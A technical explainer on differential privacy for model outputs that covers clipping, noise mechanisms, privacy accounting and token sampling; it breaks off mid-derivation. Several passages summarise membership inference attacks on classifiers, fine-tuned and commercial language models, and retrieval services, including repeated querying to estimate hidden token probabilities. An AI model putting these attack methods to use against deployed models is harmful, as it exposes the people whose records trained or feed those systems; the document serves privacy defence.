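# Bounded model outputs and differential privacy: how clipping a model's responses before randomising them sets the guarantee

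## What does it mean for a model's answers to be differentially private?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record in a dataset can affect what a computation on that dataset releases. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, trace it to a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. That paper was concerned with statistical databases, where an analyst might want a hospital's average bill without learning any one patient's bill. The same idea applies to machine learning because a model's answers can carry information about the records behind it. One way to limit that information is to clip each response, which means forcing it into a fixed range, and then add noise or pick the answer partly at random. The range limits how far one record can move the response, and the randomness hides a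 movement of that size.

### How answers reveal records

Many organisations keep a model on their own servers and let outsiders see only its answers, as credit bureaus do with their scoring models (Dwork and Feldman, 2018, *Privacy-preserving Prediction*). Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that these answers can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. Their attack, called membership inference, used "shadow models" that imitated the target and whose training records they knew. They then trained a classifier to distinguish a shadow model's outputs on those records from its outputs on others. Against models of retail purchases trained on 10,000 records, the classifier reached a median accuracy of 94% on Google's commercial service and 74% on Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. Membership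 can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a patient was in the training data learns the diagnosis.

For language models the evidence is more mixed, and much depends on how the model was trained on the data. In pre-training, a model typically processes each text once or a few times among billions of words. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts a model had processed before a saved checkpoint with texts it would process only afterwards, so both groups came from the same source. Six published attacks did no better than chance at telling the groups apart, on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier successes had often come from a flawed test. The WikiMIA benchmark uses old Wikipedia articles as members and recent ones as non-members, and a classifier that only counts words,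 with no access to the model, can identify 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate.

That flaw casts doubt on a more alarming result. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, used only generated text to identify an average of 42% of members at a 5% false positive rate on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. They tested on 240 texts from a newer benchmark in the WikiMIA family, so some of the signal may come from the texts rather than the models' training. The most careful positive evidence is weaker. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to calibrate their attack. The attack beat chance, but with ordinary single-pass training its AUC (the probability that a random member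 scores higher than a random non-member) stayed below 0.7.

Fine-tuning, where a model trains further on a small dataset and often passes over it several times, leaks far more. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) identified 66.3% of the members of a fine-tuned GPT-2's training set at a 1% false positive rate, though their attack needs the model's token probabilities as well as its text. Leakage also depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. On another dataset, they identified 82.6% of members when fine-tuning updated all of GPT-2's weights, but 1.5% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

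Records can also leak when no model has been trained on them. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, attacked a service that looks up similar solved examples in a private collection and adds them to each prompt. They sent a question with only the opening words of the document it concerned. If the whole document was in the collection, the service tended to fetch it, and the model could then answer the question, which it couldn't have done from the opening words alone.

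### The definition

A failed attack proves little, since a better one may appear next year. Differential privacy instead limits every possible attack at once. Let M be a mechanism, meaning a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases an output, and call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

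Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The condition holds with D and D′ in either order, so it limits how much a probability can fall or rise. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so an answer that comes up 1% of the time without one patient's record can come up at most 2.7% of the time with it. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so an answer that comes up once in 22,000 tries without the record could come up almost every time with it.

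The definition translates directly into a ceiling on membership inference. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give it as a pair of inequalities, where FP is the attacker's false-positive rate and FN the share of members the attacker misses:

FP + e^ε · FN ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · FP + FN ≥ 1 − δ.

Under a pure guarantee with ε = 1, an attacker who tolerates 1% false positives can identify at most 2.7% of members, whatever the attacker's computing power or outside knowledge. The 66.3% on the fine-tuned GPT-2 would be impossible under any pure guarantee with ε below about 4.2. At ε = 10 the ceiling is above 99.99%, which rules out almost nothing. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that ε up to 10 is common in deep learning, while simple statistical queries usually keep ε below 1. A mechanism with ε = 10 may well leak much less than the formula permits, but showing that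 requires evidence beyond the formula.

A mechanism can satisfy the guarantee with slack δ and still expose each record outright with probability δ. In a dataset of n records, this worst case would expose δn records on average, so Ponomareva and colleagues repeat the standard advice to set δ far below 1/n.

Differential privacy does not stop a model from revealing facts about people in general. If a model learns that a visible trait is associated with a genetic disease, anyone can infer that a stranger with the trait is more likely to have the disease, even if the stranger was never in the data. Protecting individual records cannot prevent this inference.

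### Which records, and what counts as a neighbour

Two systems with the same ε can offer different protection, because "differ in one record" can be defined in several ways. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under zero-out, a blank entry replaces the record, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed. Under replace-one, any other record can replace it. Suppose a mechanism sums numbers between −1 and 1. Adding, removing or blanking a number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2. For the same ε, replace-one is therefore roughly twice as strong a guarantee as the other two.

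The choice has practical consequences for prompts. *InvisibleInk* (2025), a method for generating text from sensitive reference documents, mainly uses a version in which an empty string replaces the missing document. Under add-or-remove, the mechanism would also have to hide the number of documents.

What counts as a "record" matters at least as much. If one person contributes up to 20 training examples, the general conversion given by Ponomareva and colleagues turns a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each example into one of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the person, and an ε of 40 offers no meaningful protection.

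The private records can be training examples, as in the classic case, or examples in a prompt, as in the retrieval service that Kulkarni and colleagues attacked. In the second case, the model's own training data is not relevant. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for private records in prompts that runs the model on separate subsets of them and combines the resulting word probabilities under a differentially private mechanism.

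A single document that a user submits for rewriting is harder to protect, because there are no other records to mask its influence on the output. Protecting the whole document would require any two documents, however different, to produce similar outputs. This condition is called local differential privacy, and it usually reduces quality a great deal. *DP-Fusion* (2025) limits only the influence of chosen sensitive tokens, such as names, on the paraphrase and uses the rest of the text without that limit.

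A guarantee for one of these kinds of data does not cover another. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a model that changes an image's style but not its content. If the user's picture was private, the result is private too, however well the developer protected the training set.

### Sensitivity and the three basic mechanisms

How much randomness a mechanism needs depends on how much there is to hide. The sensitivity Δ of a computed quantity f is its largest change between any two neighbouring datasets, before any randomisation:

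Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖.

The maximum is taken over all possible pairs of neighbours, not just those involving the dataset at hand. The two usual measures of change for a list of numbers are the sum of the absolute changes in its entries, used in Δ₁, and the straight-line distance, used in Δ₂. A count of records has sensitivity 1 when neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one record.

Three standard mechanisms turn a known sensitivity into a guarantee:

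| Mechanism | What it releases | Amount of randomness | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | f(D) plus Laplace noise in each entry | noise scale Δ₁/ε | ε, with δ = 0 |
| Gaussian | f(D) plus normal noise in each entry | standard deviation Δ₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε below 1 | (ε, δ) |
| Exponential | one option r from a public list, where r has score G(D, r) | probability proportional to exp(ε · G(D, r) / 2Δ) | ε, with δ = 0 |

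Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. Its standard deviation is √2 times its scale. For a single number with sensitivity 1 and ε = 0.5, the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8, against 9.7 for the Gaussian mechanism at δ = 10⁻⁵. For long lists, the Laplace mechanism adds more noise than the Gaussian. If one record can move each of 100 entries by 1, then Δ₁ is 100 but Δ₂ is only 10, and the standard deviations become about 283 for Laplace and 97 for Gaussian. A model that returns scores for thousands of classes or tokens is an example of the long-list case.

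The exponential mechanism suits non-numerical answers, such as labels or words. In its formula, Δ is the largest change one record can make to any option's score. Higher-scoring options are exponentially more likely to be chosen, but none is certain to be. A language model that samples its next token from its scores already uses a formula of this form.

### Privacy loss

The definition can also be stated in terms of single outputs. For an output y, the privacy loss is

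L(y) = ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] ),

with probability densities in place of probabilities when outputs are continuous. A large positive value means that y is much better evidence for D than for D′. Pure differential privacy requires that L never exceed ε. The (ε, δ) version amounts to saying that L exceeds ε with probability at most δ, up to a small loss in the parameters, as Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, explain.

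Other versions limit an average instead of a maximum. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, between two output distributions P and Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln( E[ (P(y)/Q(y))^α ] ) / (α − 1), with y drawn from Q.

A higher order gives more weight to rare outputs with very large ratios. Rényi differential privacy sets a limit on this quantity at a chosen order. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which Bun and Steinke introduced, covers all orders with one number ρ by requiring D_α ≤ ρα for every α above 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives exactly ρ = Δ₂²/(2σ²). To return to the usual terms, one picks a δ and computes

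ε = ρ + √(4ρ ln(1/δ)).

With σ equal to five times the sensitivity, for instance, ρ is 0.02, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ that gives ε of about 0.98.

Bounds on the response, the noise and the privacy loss are easy to confuse. The Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms both need a limit on how far one record can move the response, but neither limits its noise, which can in principle take any value. The privacy loss never exceeds ε under Laplace noise, but it has no maximum under Gaussian noise, where it follows a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ when the response moves by the full Δ₂.

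### Paying once or paying per answer

Two properties of differential privacy determine a service's total privacy loss. The first is post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does with a mechanism's output can weaken the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the data. The second is composition, which means that when several mechanisms use the same data, their ε values add up, and so do their δ values. If each mechanism works on a separate part of the data, the total is only the largest ε and the largest δ.

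In private training, the developer adds randomness while fitting the model, most often with DP-SGD, which clips the training updates and adds noise to them. The finished parameters are then differentially private, and so is every later answer, because it is post-processing of those parameters. The model's owner can answer any number of questions, or publish the model, without further privacy loss.

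Private prediction leaves the model unchanged and randomises each answer. The model must stay hidden because its parameters have no privacy guarantee. Each answer uses the private data again, and Dwork and Feldman define the guarantee over the whole exchange of questions and answers, including questions that an attacker chooses after reading earlier replies. The owner therefore needs a total privacy budget, ε, to cover all the answers. In the simplest scheme described in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020), an owner who plans to give B answers allots ε/B to each. With ε = 1 and 100 answers, each answer gets 0.01, and its Laplace noise must be 100 times as large as it would be if the owner gave only one answer.

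Better accounting gives a smaller total ε, but the total still grows with each answer. Under zCDP the values of ρ add up, so a hundred answers with Gaussian noise at ρ = 0.02 each have a total ρ of 2. This converts to an ε of about 11.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is already a weak guarantee. Adding up the hundred separate ε values would have given 98, with a δ a hundred times larger. Under zCDP, ε grows at first roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

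Each private answer uses up some of the privacy budget, but for some problems, producing one answer takes far less data than producing a whole private model. Dwork and Feldman's most striking example is learning a cut-off point on a line. With pure differential privacy, the number of examples needed to learn a private model grows without limit as the number of possible cut-offs increases. For their method of making a single private prediction, the number of examples needed does not depend on how many cut-offs are possible.

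### Why the response needs a bound

Both additive mechanisms scale their noise to the sensitivity, and the exponential mechanism divides its scores by it, so all three require knowing the sensitivity. For private prediction, this is how far the model's response to a fixed question can move when one training record is changed and the model is retrained. Dwork and Feldman call a learning algorithm uniformly prediction stable with rate γ if this movement never exceeds γ, for any question and any pair of neighbouring datasets. Adding Laplace noise of scale γ/ε then makes a single numerical prediction private.

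For a few simple models, there is a proven limit on how far one training record can move the outputs. Van der Maaten and Hannun use such a limit for linear classifiers with a convex loss and inputs of limited size, where one record can move the vector of class scores by at most 2K/(Nλ). Here N is the number of training records, λ is the strength of the regularisation that keeps the parameters small, and K is a constant of the loss function. More data and stronger regularisation both lower this limit.

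The argument depends on those assumptions, which a deep neural network does not satisfy. Its raw scores can be any real numbers, and ordinary training does not limit how far one unusual record can shift them. The sensitivity may be infinite, or finite but too hard to calculate. Retraining the model a few hundred times and measuring the changes would not determine the sensitivity, because it is defined by the worst pair of neighbours and an experiment samples only a few pairs. If the sensitivity Δ is infinite, the Laplace and Gaussian formulas give infinite noise, and the exponential mechanism selects every option on a finite list with equal probability.

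Clipping every response to the range from −C to C limits the sensitivity to at most 2C, because two numbers in that range cannot differ by more than that. This bound holds whatever happened in training, so it requires no theory of how the model learns. Choosing C involves a trade-off, since a narrow range distorts the responses that fall outside it and a wide range requires more noise on every answer.

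## Is a model with bounded outputs private without further steps?

Bounded outputs alone do not make a model differentially private. A bound limits how far an answer can move when one record changes, whereas differential privacy limits how much the probability of an answer can change. Suppose a classifier always returns 0 or 1, and for one question it returns 1 if Alice's record was in the training data and 0 otherwise. The answer 1 then has probability 1 under one dataset and 0 under its neighbour. The privacy loss is the logarithm of 1 divided by 0, which is infinite, so no finite ε is large enough. Allowing a nonzero δ doesn't help, because the definition would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which means δ = 1, and every mechanism satisfies the definition when δ = 1.

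A nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the most similar training record, can behave this way. Anyone who enters Alice's details gets her label if she is in the data, and another person's label if she isn't.

A deterministic model is differentially private only if its answers do not depend on its training data. If it answers some question differently on two datasets, one can turn the first dataset into the second by changing one record at a time. The answer must switch at some step, and the datasets just before and after that step are neighbours, so the privacy loss between them is infinite. Ordinary training does involve some randomness, such as in the starting values of the parameters, which may move the probability of an answer away from zero or one. But this randomness does not establish a value of ε without a proven limit on the ratio of those probabilities between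 neighbouring datasets.

### What attackers learn from labels alone

The first membership inference attacks relied on a classifier's confidence scores, and Li and Zhang (2021) noted in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* that a service could easily blunt them by returning only the predicted label. A label is about as coarse as an answer can be, but it still leaks information about whether a record was in the training data.

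The simplest label-only attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. If half the candidates are members, this "gap attack" is right with probability

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

In *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked several image classifiers, including one that labelled 100% of its training pictures correctly but only 29.6% of new ones. The gap attack would be right 85% of the time on that model, using one query per picture.

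Attackers can learn more by asking several related questions. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered a picture until the predicted label changed, and used the size of the smallest such alteration to infer whether the picture was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary (the border between inputs that get different labels) away from the training records, so changing their labels usually takes a larger alteration. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the distance to the boundary determines the confidence score exactly, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected something similar to hold for neural networks. Their attack combined thousands of labels, each carrying very little information, and did at least as well as one that used all the confidence scores the service had withheld.

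The same experiments exposed a weakness in defences that distort the confidence scores but leave the labels unchanged. One of these, MemGuard, adds noise designed to fool known attacks, but it barely hindered an attacker who ignored the scores. The noise did not limit the probability ratio of the labels, so it gave them no privacy guarantee.

Later attacks have mostly needed fewer questions. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) needed one per record, where the best earlier label-only attacks took about 6,000, though the attacker first had to train substitute models on other data. Li and colleagues moved each picture in equal steps towards a plain white image and noted the step at which the label changed. They compared that step with the results on 256 models of their own, none of which had trained on the picture. With 50 questions per picture, they identified 2.9% of one model's members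 at a 0.1% false-positive rate, against 0.18% for the best earlier attack.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, used the labels to train a copy of the target model and ran the attack on the copy, so testing more records required no further queries. In *XposedMIA* (2026), Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues exploited the explanations that some services return with each label, such as the smallest change to a loan application that would have reversed the decision. Such an explanation roughly gives the record's distance to the decision boundary. After calibration on as few as 30 records, the attack needed one query per target record and reached success rates of up to 95%.

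All of this depends heavily on overfitting, a gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. When that gap was only 7 percentage points, the attack by Li and colleagues identified 0.16% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, barely better than guessing. This is reassuring for typical records but not for unusual ones. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differentially private training and strong L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, helped protect outliers. Oksuz and colleagues are more pessimistic about regularisation. Of the defences they tried, only strong differential privacy had more than a limited effect.

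A language model that returns text without token probabilities is like a classifier that returns only a label. The older label-only attacks work poorly on pre-trained models, according to *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), because training passes over each text only a few times. But attackers can still estimate the hidden probabilities. Niu and colleagues asked commercial models for the next word ten times at each point in a text and estimated its probability from the replies, giving partial credit for words of similar meaning. A high probability doesn't by itself show that a text was in the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) points out that the model may have memorised the text, or the text may be easy to predict.

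### Clipping before and after the noise

A bounded answer therefore needs added noise to be private, and the order of clipping and adding noise matters. Suppose a model's raw response to a question is 0 on one dataset and 250 on a neighbouring one, and the owner wants answers between −1 and 1 with ε = 1. Clipping the response to that range first gives a sensitivity of 2, so the Laplace noise needs a scale of 2.

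If the owner clips the responses first, they become 0 and 1. Adding noise of scale 2 then limits the privacy loss to 0.5 for this pair and to 1 for any pair.

If the owner adds the noise first and clips afterwards, the published answer still falls within the same bounds, but the privacy loss can be very large. On the first dataset, the answer is −1 about 30% of the time. On the second, the noise would have to fall below −251 to give that answer, which has a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁵. The privacy loss at −1 is therefore 125. If the raw response had been 2,500 instead of 250, the loss would have been 1,250. The loss has no upper limit because the raw response has none.

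Clipping after adding noise is post-processing, so it preserves whatever privacy guarantee the noisy number already had. Here the number had none, because the owner scaled the noise to a lower sensitivity than the raw response had.

An owner who clips a model's responses before adding noise can safely clip again afterwards to keep the published answer in range, provided the limits don't depend on the private data. The second clipping may also improve privacy slightly. *Privacy Amplification for the Gaussian Mechanism via Bounded Support* (2024) shows that clipping after Gaussian noise can reduce the Rényi divergence, and uses this to tighten guarantees calculated for particular data instead of the worst case.

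The drawback is that many answers fall exactly at the two ends of the range. In the example above, with a true response of 0, about 61% of the published answers would be exactly −1 or 1. That can matter if an end of the range has a special meaning. *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (Holohan, Braghin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a published variance. A variance of zero means that every value in the data is identical, and a later calculation may divide by it.

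### Redrawing the noise until the answer fits

Discarding any answer that lands outside the range and drawing the noise again avoids the pile-up. Unlike clipping at the end, however, this usually breaks the guarantee, because the chance of having to redraw depends on the true value, which is private.

Take a service that averages the answers of ten models, each between 0 and 1 and each trained on a separate part of the data. One record affects one model, so it can move the average by at most 0.1. For ε = 1 the Laplace noise has scale b = 0.1/1 = 0.1. When the true value is q and the range runs from l to u, the first draw lands inside the range with probability

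p(q) = 1 − ½ · (e^(−(q−l)/b) + e^(−(u−q)/b)).

Redrawing divides the probability density of every answer inside the range by p(q), so that the total is 1 again. Now compare true averages of 0 and 0.1:

- At a true value of 0, half of all draws are negative, so p(0) is about 0.500 and redrawing doubles the density.
- At a true value of 0.1, fewer draws miss, so p(0.1) is about 0.816 and the density rises by a factor of only 1.23.

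Before any redrawing, an output of 0 was e (about 2.7) times as likely under the first value as under the second, a privacy loss of exactly 1. Redrawing adds ln(0.816/0.500), or 0.49, which raises the loss to 1.49. An output of 0 is then 4.4 times as likely under the first value, which exceeds the factor of 2.7 that the owner promised.

There is a limit to the damage. Landing in the range is itself an event that ordinary Laplace noise makes private, so its probability can differ between neighbours by a factor of at most e^ε. The loss after redrawing therefore never exceeds 2ε. An owner could simply run the noise at half the intended ε, which is safe but usually wasteful. Holohan and colleagues prove that a smaller increase is enough:

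b ≥ Δ / (ε − ln( p(l+Δ)/p(l) )).

The scale b appears on both sides because p depends on it, so one has to solve for b numerically. In the example, b is about 0.161, compared with 0.1 for plain Laplace noise and 0.2 when ε is halved.

Holohan and colleagues point to this mistake in a published design for a private naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that stores a mean and a standard deviation for each feature. The designers redrew the noise whenever a standard deviation came out negative but left the noise scale unchanged, so the classifier was less private than they claimed.

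There is one exception, which covers a basic case of private prediction. If the sensitivity equals the full width of the range, redrawing does not weaken the guarantee, and the ordinary scale is enough. The worst pair of true values is then the two ends of the range. By symmetry, both have the same chance of producing an output outside the range, so the corrections for redrawing cancel. Values closer together have different chances of doing so, but their privacy loss before the correction is smaller. For example, with a range from 0 to 1, a sensitivity of 1 and ε = 1, true values of 0 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.72 at an output of 0, which is below ε.

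A single response clipped to the range from −C to C falls under this exception. Its sensitivity and the width of its range are both 2C, so its owner can redraw Laplace noise of scale 2C/ε as often as necessary. When the owner averages several clipped responses, the sensitivity shrinks but the range stays the same, so the exception no longer applies.

In *The Bounded Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Chen and Hale (2022) restrict the normal distribution around the true value to the permitted range and rescale it so that its total probability is 1. This gives pure differential privacy, which ordinary Gaussian noise never does because its privacy loss grows without limit in the far tail. Restricting the output to a finite range removes that tail.

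The rescaling depends on the true value here too, so the usual formula for the noise does not apply. For a range from a to b, Chen and Hale prove that a variance of

σ² ≥ ((b − a) + Δ/2) · Δ / (ε − ln K(σ))

is enough, where K(σ) is the largest ratio between the rescaling factors of two neighbouring values. For the average of ten models, with ε = 1, this gives σ of about 0.36 in a range only 1 wide. The redrawn Laplace noise with its corrected scale has a standard deviation of about 0.23 before the restriction to the range, so for a single number the Gaussian version is the noisier choice. Chen and Hale also give a version for long lists, where Gaussian noise has its advantage.

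### Noise that has a maximum size

In the mechanisms above, the permitted range is fixed and every dataset can produce every answer in it. If the owner instead limits the noise so that the published answer is always within some distance A of the true one, users get a guaranteed margin of error. But the set of possible answers then shifts with the true value, which rules out pure differential privacy however large A is.

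If the true average is 0.5 on one dataset and 0.6 on its neighbour, and the noise can take any value between −2 and 2, then the first dataset can produce answers up to 2.5 and the second up to 2.6. Anyone who sees an answer of 2.55 knows that it did not come from the first dataset, so the privacy loss of that answer is infinite. A different shape of noise wouldn't help, because any noise with a maximum leaves a range of answers at the top that only one dataset can produce.

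What an owner can do is make the strip very unlikely and let δ cover it. *Privacy and Utility Tradeoff in Approximate Differential Privacy* (2018) proves that Laplace noise cut off at both ends satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the cut-off is far enough out. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) gives a formula equivalent to

A = (Δ/ε) · ln( 1 + (e^ε − 1)/(2δ) ).

With a sensitivity of 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise never has to exceed 1.14. Reducing δ to 10⁻¹⁰ only doubles the maximum, to 2.29, because the tails of Laplace noise fall off exponentially. If the average lies between 0 and 1, both maximums are larger than its whole range, so neither usefully limits the error, although most of the noise will be far smaller.

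Cut-off Laplace noise is not the best choice when a service gives many answers. Dagan and Kur (2021), in *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy*, designed noise whose density fades smoothly to zero at the edges. One version has a density proportional to exp(−1/(1 − x²)²), where x is the noise as a fraction of its maximum R. They prove that k answers, including answers to questions chosen in the light of earlier replies, are (ε, δ)-differentially private in total when R is a constant times

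Δ · √(k · ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The proof treats the total privacy loss as a sum of k small random terms, one for each answer. Because the noise is symmetric, these terms average roughly zero and tend to cancel. Their sum typically grows like √k instead of k, so noise that grows at the same rate keeps it below ε except with probability δ. Because the noise fades smoothly, the chance that any of the k answers lands in a revealing strip stays very small.

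No answer can then be off by more than R. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and its largest error over k answers grows faster, by an extra factor of about √(ln k). For a million answers, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, Dagan and Kur calculated that their maximum possible error was 28% below the level that Gaussian noise stays under with 99.9% probability. The advantage shrinks for fewer answers, and the theorem does not cover extremely small values of δ.

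Bounded noise does not replace clipping, because Dagan and Kur assume that one record can change each answer by at most Δ, and R is proportional to Δ. Bounding the noise also does not bound the privacy loss, which is infinite in the strips at the edge.

### Dropping the unlikely words

Infinite privacy loss can also arise when no one adds noise. Language models already choose each token at random, and most services improve the text with top-k sampling, which draws only from the k tokens with the highest logits. If the logits depend on private documents, so does the list of k candidates, and *InvisibleInk* shows that this dependence is enough to break the privacy guarantee.

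Suppose a model samples only from the k words with the highest logits, where k is 2, and is completing a medical note from several patients' files. With one patient's file included, the logits are 3.0 for "asthma", 2.1 for "angina" and 2.0 for "anaemia". Without that file, the logit for "angina" is 1.9 and the others are unchanged. Clipping would probably leave this small change of 0.2 alone. But the model writes "angina" 29% of the time with the file and never without it, because the word drops to third place. Anyone who knows the other files and sees "angina" can therefore be certain that this patient's file was included. The privacy loss is infinite, and δ would have to be at least 0.29 to cover it.

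A smaller clip bound would not solve this, because even a slight difference in logits can change which token ranks second and which ranks third. Sampling from the whole vocabulary would give every token some probability under both datasets, which solves the problem but makes the text worse. *InvisibleInk* instead chooses a short list of candidate tokens using logits computed without the private documents.

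## How does an output bound become a value of epsilon?

If every possible answer has a nonzero probability under both datasets, the privacy loss is finite. Its maximum depends on the clip bound and the amount of randomness.

### From the bound to the sensitivity

A single response clipped to the range from −C to C has sensitivity Δ = 2C, the width of the range. A probability lies between 0 and 1 without any clipping, so its sensitivity is 1, and a guarantee of ε = 1 needs Laplace noise of scale 1. The noise scale then equals the width of the range, which makes the published number nearly useless.

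The usual remedy, called subsample-and-aggregate, is to average the clipped responses of m models, each trained or prompted on a separate part of the records. One record can change only one response, so it moves the average by at most 2C/m. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the average of 100 of them has sensitivity 0.01, and Laplace noise of scale 0.01 gives the same ε = 1 as before. This requires 100 models instead of one, each with a hundredth of the data.

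The sensitivity is 2C/m when one record is replaced with another, but only C/m when it is replaced with a blank entry that contributes exactly zero. *InvisibleInk* proves both figures for clipped logits and notes that an empty string is not such a blank. A language model that receives no document still produces logits, which can be anywhere in the range, so the sensitivity is still 2C/m when a document is replaced with an empty string. Some published work has used the wrong factor.

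Adding or removing a record raises a different problem, because the number of responses may change and an average divides by that number. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, instead divide by a fixed number s chosen in advance, so one extra response changes the result by at most C/s. They also require that the part each record is assigned to depend only on that record, for example through a hash function, which turns the record's text into a fixed but arbitrary-looking number. If the assignment also depended on other records, adding one record could reshuffle all the parts and change every response.

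Retrieval makes it harder to limit a record's influence to one response. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that looks up the K documents most relevant to a question and averages one clipped response from each. Adding a document to the collection can push another out of the top K. One response then replaces another, so the sensitivity is 2C/K even though the two collections differ by only one added document.

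### Lists of scores

When a model returns a list of scores and the owner clips each one separately, one record can move each averaged score by at most Δ, but it may move all of them at once. With k classes, the changes can add up to kΔ, and the straight-line distance can reach √k · Δ.

Laplace noise therefore has to grow in proportion to k. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that no better analysis can avoid this under pure differential privacy if one record can move every score by the full Δ in the same direction. Gaussian noise, which *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses, grows with √k.

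The exponential mechanism is calibrated only to Δ, the largest change in any single score, so the number of classes, k, does not affect its ε. More classes can reduce accuracy, but the bound on the loss grows only logarithmically. On average, the chosen class scores at most (2Δ/ε) · ln k below the best one, according to *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* (Rogers and Steinke, 2021).

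Suppose that 100 models each score the classes between −1 and 1, so that replacing a record moves each average score by at most 0.02. With ε = 0.5, and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the Gaussian mechanism, the formulas give:

| Number of classes | Laplace noise on each score (standard deviation) | Gaussian noise on each score (standard deviation) | Exponential mechanism: average shortfall of the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
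| 10 | 0.57 | 0.67 | at most 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 6.7 | at most 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 5,700 | 67 | at most 0.92 |

The scores span a range only 2 wide, so at 1,000 classes both the Laplace and the Gaussian noise are much larger than that range. The comparison is not quite even, because the Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms publish every score and the exponential mechanism publishes only the name of one class. But a service that needs only the name has no reason to publish the scores.

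An owner who wants to publish all the scores can instead clip the whole list, shrinking it to a straight-line length of C whenever it is longer. Replacing a record then moves the average by a distance of at most 2C/m, however many classes there are. In the example, with C = 1, the Gaussian noise on each score stays at 0.21. But 1,000 scores with a combined length of 1 are typically about 0.03 each, so the noise still hides them unless a few are much larger than the rest. *Private PoEtry* (2026), a method for answering questions from private examples in a prompt, clips log-probabilities one by one for the exponential mechanism and limits the length of the whole list for the Gaussian mechanism.

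A list of probabilities needs no clipping because its Euclidean length never exceeds 1, but adding noise to it works badly for a large vocabulary. Amin and colleagues got good text by averaging the logits from 250 prompts, with C = 10 and a temperature of 2, and sampling each token from the result. They calculated that adding Gaussian noise to the averaged token probabilities instead would require a standard deviation of 0.2 for the same privacy guarantee. Their model's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the largest noise value would typically be about 0.9, and a nonsense token would often have the highest score.

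### Sampling tokens is an exponential mechanism

Let u(y) be the averaged, clipped logit of token y. At temperature T, a language model chooses y with probability

e^(u(y)/T) / W,

where W is the sum of e^(u/T) over all tokens. This way of turning scores into probabilities is called a softmax. The exponential mechanism chooses y with probability proportional to exp(ε · u(y) / 2Δ), which is the same formula when 1/T equals ε/2Δ. Ordinary sampling from clipped logits is therefore already differentially private, with

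ε = 2Δ/T.

The owner adds no noise beyond the sampling. Raising the temperature makes the choices more random and lowers ε. As the temperature approaches zero, the model becomes deterministic, always picking the token with the highest logit, so ε grows without limit.

Another way to sample, equivalent to the exponential mechanism, makes it clearer why the size of the vocabulary doesn't matter. In *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, Durfee and Rogers (2019) add noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and keep the option with the highest noisy score. Every token gets noise, but only the winning token is released. Publishing its noisy score as well would break the guarantee, because Gumbel noise does not make a number differentially private.

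Working out the privacy loss directly shows where the 2 in 2Δ/T comes from. Write u′ and W′ for the averaged logits and their sum under the neighbouring dataset. The privacy loss of token y is

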